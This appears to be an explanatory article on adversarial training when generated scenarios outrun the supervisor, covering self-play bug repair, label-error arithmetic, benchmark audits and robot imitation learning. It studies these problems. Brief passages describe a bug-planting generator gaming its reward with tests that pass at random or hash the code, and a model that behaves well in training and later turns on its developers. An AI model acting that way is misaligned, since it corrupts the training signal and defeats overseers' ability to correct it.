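# When Adversarially Generated Training Scenarios Exceed the Supervisor's Competence

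## What does it mean for a training scenario to exceed its supervisor?

Adversarial training aims to make a machine-learning model more reliable by finding situations in which it fails and training it on them. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes it as using an adversary to generate training examples to improve the model's worst-case performance. AI companies use the method on commercial systems. OpenAI trains attack models that write malicious prompts, and according to *GPT-Red* (2026), it has used them to train each production model since GPT-5.2.

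Besides the model being trained, the method needs a generator and a supervisor. The generator is a person, program or model that searches for scenarios on which the trained model does badly. A scenario might be a prompt, a question, a robot's position or a simulated environment. The supervisor supplies the training signal, and can be a person, another AI model, or tests and answer keys written in advance. The signal can be a label, which is a verdict on the model's output or a stated right answer, or a demonstration of how to do the task, which the model learns to imitate.

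A good generator keeps finding harder scenarios, and nothing in the method guarantees that the supervisor can handle them. When the supervisor cannot, training usually continues with a signal that may be wrong.

### The training loop

Software repair is a convenient example because every step is visible. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one language model both inserts bugs and fixes them.

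A round begins with a working software project. The model, acting as the generator, explores the code, works out how to run the project's tests, and introduces a bug, for instance by deleting code or undoing an old fix. It also removes or weakens the tests that would catch the bug. Automatic checks then discard faulty submissions. The chosen tests must pass on the original code, some of them must fail once the bug is introduced, and every altered file must contribute to the failure.

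The same model, now acting as a coding assistant, receives the broken project. Instead of a written bug report, it gets the missing tests, which specify what the code should do. It typically makes eight separate attempts at a repair. The supervisor here is the original test suite. An attempt that passes every test gets a reward of +1, and any other attempt gets −1. Training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely, and the updated model goes back to planting bugs. A failed repair can itself become the next bug, which is more tangled than the original.

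The generator's reward depends on whether its bug is valid and on *s*, the share of repair attempts that succeed. A valid bug that the assistant fixes sometimes but not always earns 1 − 1.8*s*, a valid bug that it always or never fixes earns −0.8, and an invalid bug earns −1. For example, a bug fixed in one of eight attempts earns 0.775, while one fixed in seven of eight earns −0.575. This formula favors bugs near the limit of the assistant's ability, which moves as the assistant improves. It did only slightly better than a reward that ignored *s*, perhaps because eight attempts give a noisy estimate. The bugs kept changing under either reward, since the model planting them was also learning. After training, the model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro.

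Many tasks, such as writing an essay or giving advice, have no tests to run, so people supply the training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters typically compare pairs of outputs, and training shifts the model toward the kind they prefer. A reward model, trained to predict their ratings, scores outputs in their place during most of training, since no team of people could read every output.

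### Doing, judging and writing the standard

Whether a supervisor is competent depends on its role in the training loop. A supervisor that produces demonstrations has to do the task itself, one that labels outputs has to judge someone else's attempt, and one that writes tests or a rulebook has to set the standard before any attempt exists. Skill at one of these jobs is weak evidence of skill at another.

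*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added a teacher to a bug-planting loop, a stronger model whose successful repairs the student could imitate. In a preliminary test on 63 generated bugs, the student failed all four of its attempts on 47. The teacher, with the same budget per attempt, found a repair for only 17 of those 47, which left 30 bugs with no demonstration to learn from. Each of the 30 still had at least one working repair, because the tests had passed before the generator broke the code, and those tests could still check any attempt.

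Judging an answer is often easier than producing one. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three AI models wrote solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems and then checked their own work step by step, with human annotators as the reference. All three classified a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, and the reverse held on only a few problems. In principle, the gap can be very large. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) considers reward models that score an answer by how much training has raised its probability relative to the original language model. It proves that such a model can tell right answers from wrong ones even if its own chance of writing a right answer has grown by no more than a constant factor. If that chance was near zero before training, it can stay near zero. In the paper's experiment, a small model learned to verify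 Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once, but generated no correct ones.

This advantage is not reliable, though. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work in which models appear to generate better than they verify, and an earlier evaluation that found no gap in either direction on a benchmark of factual questions. Its own experiments with invented facts found a robust gap in favor of verifying, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training. Some tasks exceed both abilities. Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), imagines Amazon hiring a robot as chief executive and having to reward it for decisions that serve long-run profit. The people giving the reward could not make those decisions themselves, and could not be confident in their evaluations either.

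Writing the standard in advance is hard for a different reason, because the author has to foresee attempts that nobody has yet made. Wei and colleagues erase a project's version history before handing over the broken code, so that the assistant can't look up the original. They also restore the test files before scoring, in case the assistant has edited them. Even then, as Liang and colleagues warn, passing the tests does not guarantee that a patch is correct or secure. Rulebooks for human labelers have similar gaps. *Redwood Research's current project* (2021) describes how Redwood, an AI safety organization, asked people to flag injuries in fan fiction under rules that exempted skeletons and robots, and the labelers had to ask whether vampires and the Terminator counted.

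Competence also varies from case to case within a single job. Liang and colleagues repeated their training with a teacher that was slightly worse overall than the untrained student, solving 192 of 731 benchmark problems against the student's 199. The student still learned from the bugs that only the teacher could fix. On the 688 problems that all the models completed, the trained student solved 208, compared with 195 before training and 192 for the teacher. A supervisor can therefore be weaker than the model on average and still be useful on many scenarios. By the same reasoning, some scenarios will exceed a supervisor that is stronger on average.

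### Three ways to exceed a supervisor

Suppose the coding assistant's supervisor is now an experienced programmer who reviews repairs by hand. The generator produces a bug report about an online shop that occasionally swaps two customers' payments, and the assistant submits a patch.

The patch might make the swap rarer without preventing it. The reviewer runs the program a few dozen times, sees no swap, and approves. This case has a right answer, and the supervisor has given the wrong label without realizing it.

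Alternatively, the reviewer might see that the repair depends on the inner workings of a database they have never studied. A supervisor who recognizes this gap in their knowledge can decline to label the patch, ask a colleague, or take a week to read up.

Or the report itself might be flawed. It could require every payment to finish within one second and also to wait for a confirmation that takes three. No patch can satisfy both demands, so the scenario is ill-posed, meaning contradictory, underspecified or impossible to solve. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues show how a generator could produce such scenarios on purpose. If it controlled the tests, it could write one that passes at random with a fixed probability, whatever the assistant submits. The generator would earn its maximum reward indefinitely, and the assistant would learn nothing useful. Banning random tests would not be enough,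 because a test can compute its verdict from a numerical fingerprint of the submitted code. The same code then always gets the same result, but that result doesn't depend on the quality of the repair. These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues note that even a very capable generator may not find them if it is unaware of the game it is in.

The confident wrong label is the hardest of these situations to notice. A reviewer who abstains leaves a record of it. Ill-posed scenarios often leave traces too, such as verdicts that change when someone repeats the test (though a clever disguise can prevent this) or a success rate that never rises however long training continues. But a wrong label given in good faith looks exactly like a right one in the training data. If the reviewer rejects a correct patch from the assistant, the log shows one more failure found, which is what the generator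 was supposed to deliver.

Asking the supervisor again helps only with random slips. A systematic error is one the supervisor makes repeatedly on a recognizable kind of case, so the second verdict will probably match the first. Agreement among several reviewers is little reassurance if they all learned the same misconception. Exposing the error takes a better-informed supervisor, and a project that had one available for every scenario would presumably have used it from the start.

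In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris (2024) distinguishes actions that people could never evaluate from actions that they could eventually evaluate, but at too high a cost to do so every time. He considers the second kind more central, at least for early powerful systems that are not much smarter than people. On that view, whether a scenario exceeds its supervisor depends on the budget. The payment patch exceeds a reviewer with ten minutes, but perhaps not the same reviewer with a week. A project could then pay for careful labels on a small sample and use them to estimate how often the cheap labels are wrong. However, the estimate would apply to the sampled scenarios, and by then the generator will be producing different ones. For sufficiently subtle actions, a full evaluation would cost more than the entire project, so the distinction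 between the two kinds disappears.

### High stakes and hard oversight

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. It has tended to study unreliable models and overmatched supervisors as separate problems, a division that goes back to Paul Christiano. His *Low stakes alignment* (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behavior matters, measured over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain.

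In the formal version, let *ρ* be the most that any single decision can change the total value, *k* the number of decisions made before retraining can take account of a new case, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with an aligned model, to be at most of the order of *ρk*√*T*. The average shortfall per decision is then at most of the order of *ρk*/√*T*, which shrinks toward zero as the system keeps running. If a single decision could cause an irreversible catastrophe, *ρ* is so large that the bound is too loose to be useful. Mathematicians can prove guarantees of this form for a well-behaved class of training problems that does not include neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks in practice.

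When stakes are low, developers don't need to anticipate rare situations. The model may behave badly when conditions change, but they can retrain it on the new cases before much harm accumulates. They still need a way to tell good decisions from bad ones, which is the problem Christiano wanted to isolate. Methods meant to let a weaker supervisor give reliable training signals to a stronger model are called scalable oversight. Proposals include debate between two models and machine-written critiques. The problem can still cause harm when stakes are low. Christiano describes a world that deteriorates in a thousand small pieces, none of which people can understand.

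Adversarial training usually starts from the opposite assumptions, that one failure could be disastrous but somebody can recognize a failure on seeing it. *Redwood Research's current project* assumes there is a slow check that reveals whether a model would do the forbidden thing, either a person looking for obviously terrible outputs or a longer deliberation. It aims to build a model that never fails this check. Redwood's test case was the injury filter for fiction. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (Redwood Research, 2022) later concluded that the filter had fallen well short of its target.

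In *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project* (2021), Christiano, who had proposed the project and sat on Redwood's board, describes two main sources of risk. An AI system might be smart enough that nobody can tell it has done something terrible until too late. Or it might behave well in training and turn on its developers once they can no longer correct it. Adversarial training is a candidate remedy for the second risk. Developers simulate tempting opportunities for the system to misbehave, then train away any misbehavior they see. Christiano hopes they can recognize misbehavior in the simulation, but only "as long as you've solved" the first problem, telling good actions from terrible ones.

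Daniel Ziegler, who led Redwood's adversarial training team, describes the same division in his interview with Filan. When Filan asks whether solving both halves would by construction produce a model that is trained on the right thing and never makes a catastrophic mistake, Ziegler answers that this is the hope, at least for alignment problems. The hope is reasonable, but it depends on the two solutions still working when combined, and there is reason to doubt that they will. An oversight method that judges ordinary outputs well may still fail on scenarios that a generator selected because something went wrong in them, and adversarial training has no defense against errors in the check it trusts.

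Scenarios that are both high-stakes and hard to oversee are easy to find. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that some alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate, even compared with other sciences, and that evaluation problems elsewhere might be lower-stakes. The coding assistant's scenarios also meet both conditions once its generator starts planting bugs in encryption software, where one hidden flaw can expose millions of users and few reviewers can spot it.

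## Why does a search for failures turn up the supervisor's own mistakes?

In practice, an adversarial search for failures finds disagreements between the model and its supervisor. When one of the coding assistant's repairs earns −1, the log shows only that the assistant offered a patch as correct and the supervisor rejected it. Either could be wrong, so the search collects the supervisor's mistakes along with the model's.

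### The arithmetic of disagreement

For yes/no labels, a short calculation shows how many of each to expect. Let *s* now stand for the share of scenarios on which the supervisor gives the wrong verdict, and *m* for the share on which the model does. Suppose for the moment that their errors are independent, so that a scenario that trips up one is no more likely to trip up the other. With only two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The supervisor alone is wrong with probability *s*(1 − *m*), and the model alone with probability *m*(1 − *s*). So the supervisor's share of the blame for disagreements is

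*s*(1 − *m*) / [*s*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *s*)].

Here is what the formula gives for 10,000 scenarios:

| Supervisor's error rate (*s*) | Model's error rate (*m*) | Only the supervisor wrong | Only the model wrong | Apparent failures | Supervisor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 400 | 1,900 | 2,300 | 17% |
| 5% | 5% | 475 | 475 | 950 | 50% |
| 5% | 1% | 495 | 95 | 590 | 84% |
| 30% | 20% | 2,400 | 1,400 | 3,800 | 63% |

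In the top three rows, the supervisor stays the same while the model improves. The model's real failures fall from 1,900 to 95, but the supervisor's mistakes rise slightly, because a better model is less likely to make the same mistake as the supervisor and so hide it. A team watching the total would see apparent failures drop from 2,300 to 590 and conclude, correctly, that training was working. But the model would have been right in about five in six of the remaining apparent failures.

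The bottom row shows what the search adds. An error rate of 5% is an average over all scenarios, and a generator does not sample them evenly. It goes where disagreements are common. The model is no worse in the bottom row than in the top one, with *m* at 20% in both, yet apparent failures rise from 23% of scenarios to 38% because the supervisor is worse. A generator that earns its reward from disagreements will therefore drift toward the region where the supervisor is weak, and 63% of what it finds there will be the supervisor's fault. (Searches that target regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the model's, are meant to avoid this, but they have to know the best achievable result.)

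When the supervisor and the model disagree, the odds that the supervisor is at fault are [*s*/(1 − *s*)] / [*m*/(1 − *m*)], the ratio of disagreements where the supervisor is wrong to those where the model is wrong. The supervisor is more likely to be at fault exactly when its error rate *s* is higher than the model's error rate *m* in the region the generator has reached. A supervisor can therefore be far more accurate than the model overall and still be more likely to be wrong in most of the cases that end up in the training set.

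### Mistakes that never look like failures

The model's mistakes and the supervisor's are probably not independent. People and models find some of the same things confusing, and a model trained on a supervisor's labels may have learned that supervisor's habits. In a yes/no task, if both make the same mistake, their answers agree and the search doesn't record a failure.

If the supervisor gets a share *s* of scenarios wrong, the model gets a share *m* wrong, and both get a share *j* wrong, then the supervisor is wrong in (*s* − *j*) / (*s* + *m* − 2*j*) of their disagreements. With *s* at 5% and *m* at 20%, independent errors would coincide on 1% of scenarios, so even a search through every scenario would expose only four-fifths of the supervisor's mistakes. If the errors coincide on 4% of scenarios instead, the search exposes only one-fifth of those mistakes, and the supervisor's share of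 the disagreements falls from 17% to about 6%. An audit of the disagreements would therefore make the labels look more accurate in the second case, although the supervisor is wrong equally often in both.

The effect reverses when the model is more accurate than the supervisor. If the model's error rate *m* is 1%, the supervisor's error rate *s* is 5%, and the supervisor shares all of the model's errors, every disagreement is the supervisor's mistake.

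Some direct evidence of shared errors comes from Land (2026), *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, which used the answers of 114 models to look for wrong labels in seven benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Item response theory, a statistical method from exam scoring, estimates test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% did have wrong labels. One leading reward model agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land suggests that it had seen the test data in training, or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark. On these mislabeled items, it would score higher than similar models even though it was wrong more often.

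Shared errors also make it less reliable to settle the disagreements by asking more models and taking a vote. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), all seven runs rejected the official answer to two questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and agreed on the same alternative. The paper treats such agreement only as a reason to review a label, since models may share a gap in knowledge or misread a question in the same way. A hand check of three questions found independent evidence that the label was wrong for only one.

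### Checking the labels behind the failures

The best evidence on how often the supervisor is at fault comes from audits of benchmarks. Benchmarks are test sets, but audits of them are a reasonable guide to errors in training sets because developers build both in similar ways, from crowd workers' labels, exam questions with answer keys, or software projects with their tests.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) describes the test that most closely matches the calculation above. It used 160 examples from each of four datasets with yes/no labels for whether a text is factually consistent with a source. Four language models, each with several prompts, labeled the examples again. Wherever their combined verdict differed from the original label, two experts judged the example without seeing the label or the verdict. In one such case, the source described Hillary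 Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016, and the original label marked "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent. The models put the chance that it was consistent at 98%, and the experts also judged it consistent.

When the models disagreed with the original label, the label was wrong in 28% of cases on a paraphrasing dataset, 43% on summarization, 46% on fact verification and 62% on dialogue. These rates come from a random sample, so a generator that sought out weak spots in the labeling would probably turn up a higher share of label errors. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of disagreements were label errors, as the formula would predict if confident models are seldom wrong. This is a problem for adversarial training, because confident failures look the most alarming and the most worth training on. The experts did not recheck labels that the models agreed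 with, so any shared errors went uncounted and the experiment can't test the independence assumption.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) studied the case in the table's third row, where the model has become very good. They gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model missed. On most benchmarks, over half the models' failures came from wrong labels or badly written questions. One arithmetic problem mentioned ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, faulty questions were more common than the errors developers had been reporting for their models.

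This procedure searches for model failures and has people check them. Vendrow and colleagues note that if every model reads an ambiguous question the way the answer key does, nobody inspects it, so their counts of faulty questions are lower bounds. They also found real failures alongside the faulty questions, which a developer would miss by blaming every remaining failure on bad labels. For example, most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, misread a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink." They took "it" to mean the pen rather than the coffee.

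### Software tests that reject correct repairs

Wei and colleagues measured their bug-fixing model on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and OpenAI has since audited both. Verified was already the product of a cleanup in 2024, when OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 software problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of the 138 problems in Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each one.

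Reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of 138 coding problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests required a particular implementation that the problem description didn't specify. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails immediately. In 26 more, the tests covered features that the description left out. One of these problems was based on a change that fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the description given to models mentions only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

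The 59.4% figure alone doesn't show how much selecting by failure raised the share of flawed problems, because nobody audited the other 362. If all of those are sound, 16.4% of the whole benchmark is flawed, and selecting by o3's failures found flawed problems at 3.6 times that rate. If they are flawed at the same rate as the 138, selection had no effect. The first case is probably closer to the truth, because o3 solved those 362 problems consistently, which is hard to do when the tests reject correct work.

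GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter, which the description does not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the software it was repairing. The faulty tests no longer produced failures because the model could recall what the answer key required, so a search using GPT-5.2 would have missed problems that a search using a less well-informed model would have caught.

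OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter read the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, and reviewers examined only those. AI agents working under a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%.

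The Pro benchmark's builders drew its tasks automatically from the history of real software projects, looking for longer and more realistic work. They didn't choose tasks because models failed them. OpenAI traces many of the faults to the tasks' origin. Programmers on those projects write tests to confirm one specific change, often after a long discussion that the model is never shown, not to define what any acceptable solution must do.

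A search for failures would miss inadequate tests, which can let an incomplete repair pass. The engineers named inadequate tests as the most common issue on 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents' figure was 4.1%. By the time of the audit, the best pass rate had reached 80.3%, which left about 144 failed tasks. Even if all of those were broken, at least 56 of the 200 tasks the agents judged broken must have passed.

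### Hard problems without a failure filter

Mathematics should be easier to supervise, since its answers are precise and a program can check them. FrontierMath is a set of research-style problems from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress. More than 60 mathematicians helped develop it, and a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. The mathematicians aimed for difficulty, but Epoch's descriptions of the process don't mention keeping problems because models had failed them. Other mathematicians reviewed every problem. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that a second review of a random sample still found errors in about 1 in 20.

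That estimate proved too low. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gave the original estimate as 7% and adopted 10% as a cautious figure, although Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Human reviewers then went through the benchmark, and Epoch released a second version in June. The change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed out of 350, a total of 42%, which is well above the original estimate.

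The early reviewers were specialists, so they more likely missed the errors for lack of time than lack of skill. If a problem takes days to solve, a reviewer will usually read the author's solution instead of solving it independently, and a second reviewer can accept a plausible mistake as easily as the first. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical", the kind a reader is likely to miss. Epoch removed 7 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier but only 5 of the 300 in the easier ones, perhaps because a faulty research problem is harder to fix.

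Errors in the answer key had also been mistaken for limits of the models. In its October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI pooled all the runs it had and found that models had solved 57% of the problems in the easier tiers at least once. It guessed that further attempts would level off below 70%, attributed 10% to errors, and concluded that models probably could not solve the remaining 20%. By the later count, 57% of the problems in those tiers had needed no correction. The match may be a coincidence, since the totals don't show whether these were the same problems. But Epoch AI reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected version, so errors in the answer key caused at least part of the apparent ceiling.

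Even a correct answer key gets harder to apply as the problems get harder. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had two AI judges compare models' answers with the official ones on more than 4,000 Olympiad-level problems. The two judges' scores for Gemini 3 Pro differed by 3.3 points on the easiest problems and 12 on the hardest. Two mathematicians then examined 100 of the judges' disagreements about GPT-5's answers. In 14, the problem or the answer key was at fault. In the rest, the benchmark's original judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it failed to recognize equal expressions written in different forms.

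In one of the 14, a correct answer was counted as a failure because the answer key was incomplete. The problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key listed four pairs, but 9 and 2 also work, since 9² + 2² = 85 is divisible by 9 × 2 − 1 = 17. GPT-5 gave a general formula that covered every case. The newer and better judge marked it wrong because it had been instructed to treat the key as correct. A more capable judge following the same instructions would have done the same.

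### Questions kept because models failed them

*Humanity's Last Exam* comes closest to an adversarial search. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) invited experts around the world to write questions at the frontier of human knowledge and tested each one on leading models before accepting it. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if all but one did. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes. They made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the test. After two rounds of human review, the public set contained 2,500.

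A filter like this favors questions with wrong answer keys. If a contributor is mistaken about the answer, a model that knows the subject will give a different one, and the question will count as one that models fail. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and that no model ever matched one. All 3,500 would pass the filter and make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that remained. The real proportions are unknown, and many of the attempts were probably revisions of the same question, but the example shows how filtering can turn an ordinary error rate into a serious one even if contributors make no more mistakes than before. A model that writes its own questions in self-play can earn a reward for invalid ones in the same way.

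Human reviewers were supposed to catch bad questions, but they did not have to verify a solution if checking it would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, later examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions with outside experts and found that published research directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers. It blamed the incentive to write questions that models would get wrong. For example, the official answer to a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 was oganesson. Only a handful of oganesson atoms have ever existed. Chemists predict that it would be a solid, and some doubt that it would behave like a noble gas.

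Phan and colleagues ran their own checks and found lower rates, with experts disagreeing with 15.4% of answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Much of the gap comes from the rules of the audit. Their procedure used several reviewers and let the question's author reply. On the health-related questions, the rate rises from 18% to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count as disagreement. The stricter procedure is defensible, because a single reviewer sometimes missed an old paper that settled the question. Even the lowest figure is about three times the 5% in the illustration, and it describes the set after rounds of review and correction.

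The benchmark can also be used to roughly measure the enrichment that OpenAI's audit left open. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668 as written and revised 1,143, though some of those had faults only in the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. On the text questions where they changed the problem or the answer, seven models scored between 8% and 20% before the corrections and between 43% and 52% after. Roughly a third of the models' answers to these questions had therefore been marked wrong only because of errors in the benchmark. About half were still wrong after the corrections. This is possible because the questions have many possible answers, so the model and the key can disagree and both be wrong, which cannot happen with yes/no labels.

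GPT-5.2 failed 86% of these faulty questions in their original form, compared with 67% of the whole set, so faulty questions were about 1.3 times as common among its failures as overall. This effect is modest and probably overestimated, since Zhai and colleagues used disagreement with models as one of their clues when looking for faults. But even if GPT-5.2 had failed every faulty question, the ratio would have been only 1.5, because it failed two-thirds of all the questions. For a model that fails a tenth of the test, the ratio could reach ten.

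The other 689 questions remain unresolved. Some rest on unstated conventions, some on disputed facts, and some need a specialist the project did not have. In physics, engineering and the humanities, most of the answers that did not pass the first check were ultimately classified as uncertain, not wrong. When a model's answer to one of these questions differs from the benchmark's, it is counted as a failure, even though the experts who audited the benchmark could not determine whether the model or the benchmark was wrong.

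## What happens when people must teach a robot in situations they handle badly?

The benchmark audits show how often a supervisor's answer is wrong, but not how a system behaves after training on such answers. Robotics researchers have measured that more directly. Their supervisors usually have to perform the task themselves, often from an awkward position the robot has reached, and the researchers can then test how well the trained robot performs.

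### Labeling the states a robot reaches

In imitation learning, a robot learns a task by copying an expert. It learns a policy, a rule (now usually a neural network) that turns each observation into an action. The simplest method, behavior cloning, records the expert performing the task and trains the policy to predict the expert's action in every recorded state, meaning the situation of the robot and its surroundings at one moment. The recordings contain only states the expert reaches, so one small mistake puts the robot in a slightly unfamiliar state, where a second mistake is more likely, and the errors compound.

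DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, adds the missing states to the training data. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) sets out the procedure:

1. The expert performs the task, and the robot learns a first policy from the recording.
2. The robot attempts the task with that policy.
3. The expert labels every state the robot reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
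4. The new labels join all the earlier data, and the robot learns a new policy from the whole pool.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the policy that does best in validation is the final one.

In an optional version of step 2, a weighted coin toss at each moment decides whether the robot carries out its own action or the expert's, and the expert's action becomes less likely to be chosen with each round.

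Ross and colleagues tried this on a kart-racing game, with a person supplying the steering labels. The track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. With behavior cloning, the kart kept falling no matter how many laps the person drove, because the laps were all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, it stopped falling after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labeled states each. In Super Mario Bros., Mario often got stuck against obstacles when trained with behavior cloning, because the expert had always jumped well before reaching them. With DAgger, Mario learned to get free. The expert in that game was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of any move, so it presumably found a stuck Mario no harder to label than a running one.

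### The price of one wrong step

Ross and colleagues also derived a guarantee. Suppose a task takes *T* steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let *J* be the learned policy's expected total cost and *J*ₑ the expert's. If a behavior-cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a share *ε* of the states the expert visits, then

*J* ≤ *J*ₑ + *T*²*ε*,

and there are tasks on which the extra cost really does grow with the square of *T*. For DAgger, after enough rounds, the bound becomes

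*J* ≤ *J*ₑ + *uTδ* + a constant.

Here *δ* is the error of the best available policy on the states visited during training, including the bad states the robot reaches. The term *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost, in any state the robot reaches, if the expert takes over just after that action rather than just before it.

For a task of 100 steps with an error rate of 1% in both formulas, the behavior-cloning bound allows an extra cost of 100. No policy could incur more than that, so the bound is uninformative. If the expert can recover from any wrong step at a cost of 2, DAgger's term is also 2 (leaving aside the constant). But if one wrong step can put the robot in a state the expert cannot get out of, *u* can approach *T*, and DAgger's bound becomes uninformative too. This weakness shows up only in *u*, not in the expert's own record, *J*ₑ, because an expert who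 is excellent at the task rarely enters such states when working alone.

The proof relies on convenient mathematical properties that neural network training lacks. It also assumes that each state is labeled with the action the expert would really take there. This is automatically true when the expert is a planning program, but a person labeling a recording may choose a different action from the one they would take in the situation itself.

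### Ten students and a cluster of blocks

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) tested DAgger with people. Ten Berkeley students, who knew robotics but not the learning algorithms, taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four. The arm could only rotate at its base and extend or retract. A trial succeeded if some object's center ended up at least 10 cm from all the others.

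Each student taught the robot in two ways. For ordinary demonstrations, the student drove the arm with a game controller. For DAgger, the student watched a half-speed video of the robot's own attempt and used a mouse to indicate how the arm should have moved at each point. All students first gave 20 ordinary demonstrations, then 40 more trajectories with each method, in a balanced order, so there were 60 training trajectories per method. Students gave the 40 DAgger trajectories in two rounds of 20, with retraining in between. The researchers then tested each policy on 30 new arrangements of the objects. Policies trained on ordinary demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those trained with DAgger.

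Laskey and colleagues had predicted this result and offered two reasons. DAgger's states might be harder, since a robot that has entered the cluster by mistake may need to back out or turn sharply, which a person driving it never has to do. Or the students' labels might be worse, since they had to imagine the effect of a movement that the arm never made.

To check the labels, the researchers asked five of the students to drive the arm through five more demonstrations and then reproduce their own movements with the mouse. The correlation between the original and reproduced movements, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for translation, the arm's movement in and out. Because the students were labeling states from their own driving, unfamiliar states cannot explain the mismatch. Labeling after the fact was hard for them even in ordinary situations. The sample is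 small, and the test does not show whether they did even worse in states the robot reached through its own mistakes.

The evidence for harder states is less clear. On trajectories held out from training, the DAgger policies missed the labeled translation by 3.4 mm on average, compared with 2.1 mm for the others, and their rotation errors were also larger. Laskey and colleagues suggest that corrective movements are more complicated to learn. But inconsistent labels would also produce larger errors, and the held-out labels came from the same students using the same mouse.

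### When the supervisor is perfect

A simulation can eliminate bad labels. Laskey and colleagues generated 100 random grid worlds in which a robot had to reach a goal square while avoiding penalty squares, and computed the best action for every square to serve as the supervisor. With a simple linear model, DAgger did better than ordinary demonstrations. With a much more flexible model, both methods matched the supervisor at the same rate, so DAgger's extra states neither helped nor hurt. This makes poor labels more likely to be the main cause of the students' result. However, a grid of 225 squares is far easier to learn than pushing objects around from camera images, and 60 trajectories may not have been enough for the students' networks.

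In another version, the supervisor gave a random label 30% of the time. Both methods needed more data but still reached the supervisor's true level of performance, because random errors cancel out, which people's errors may not do. Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, had 34 people correct twelve pre-recorded drives in a simulator, using a steering wheel that had no effect on the car. A planner supplied the ideal steering for comparison. By learning each person's style of correcting, the researchers' model improved the labels by 63%, which it could not have done if the errors had been random. In tests with artificial drivers, the model detected habits such as steering late or turning too far. A robot that copies a late driver will steer late however many corrections that driver supplies. The planner's route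 is not the only good one, though, so some of the difference between people's steering and the planner's may reflect preference rather than error.

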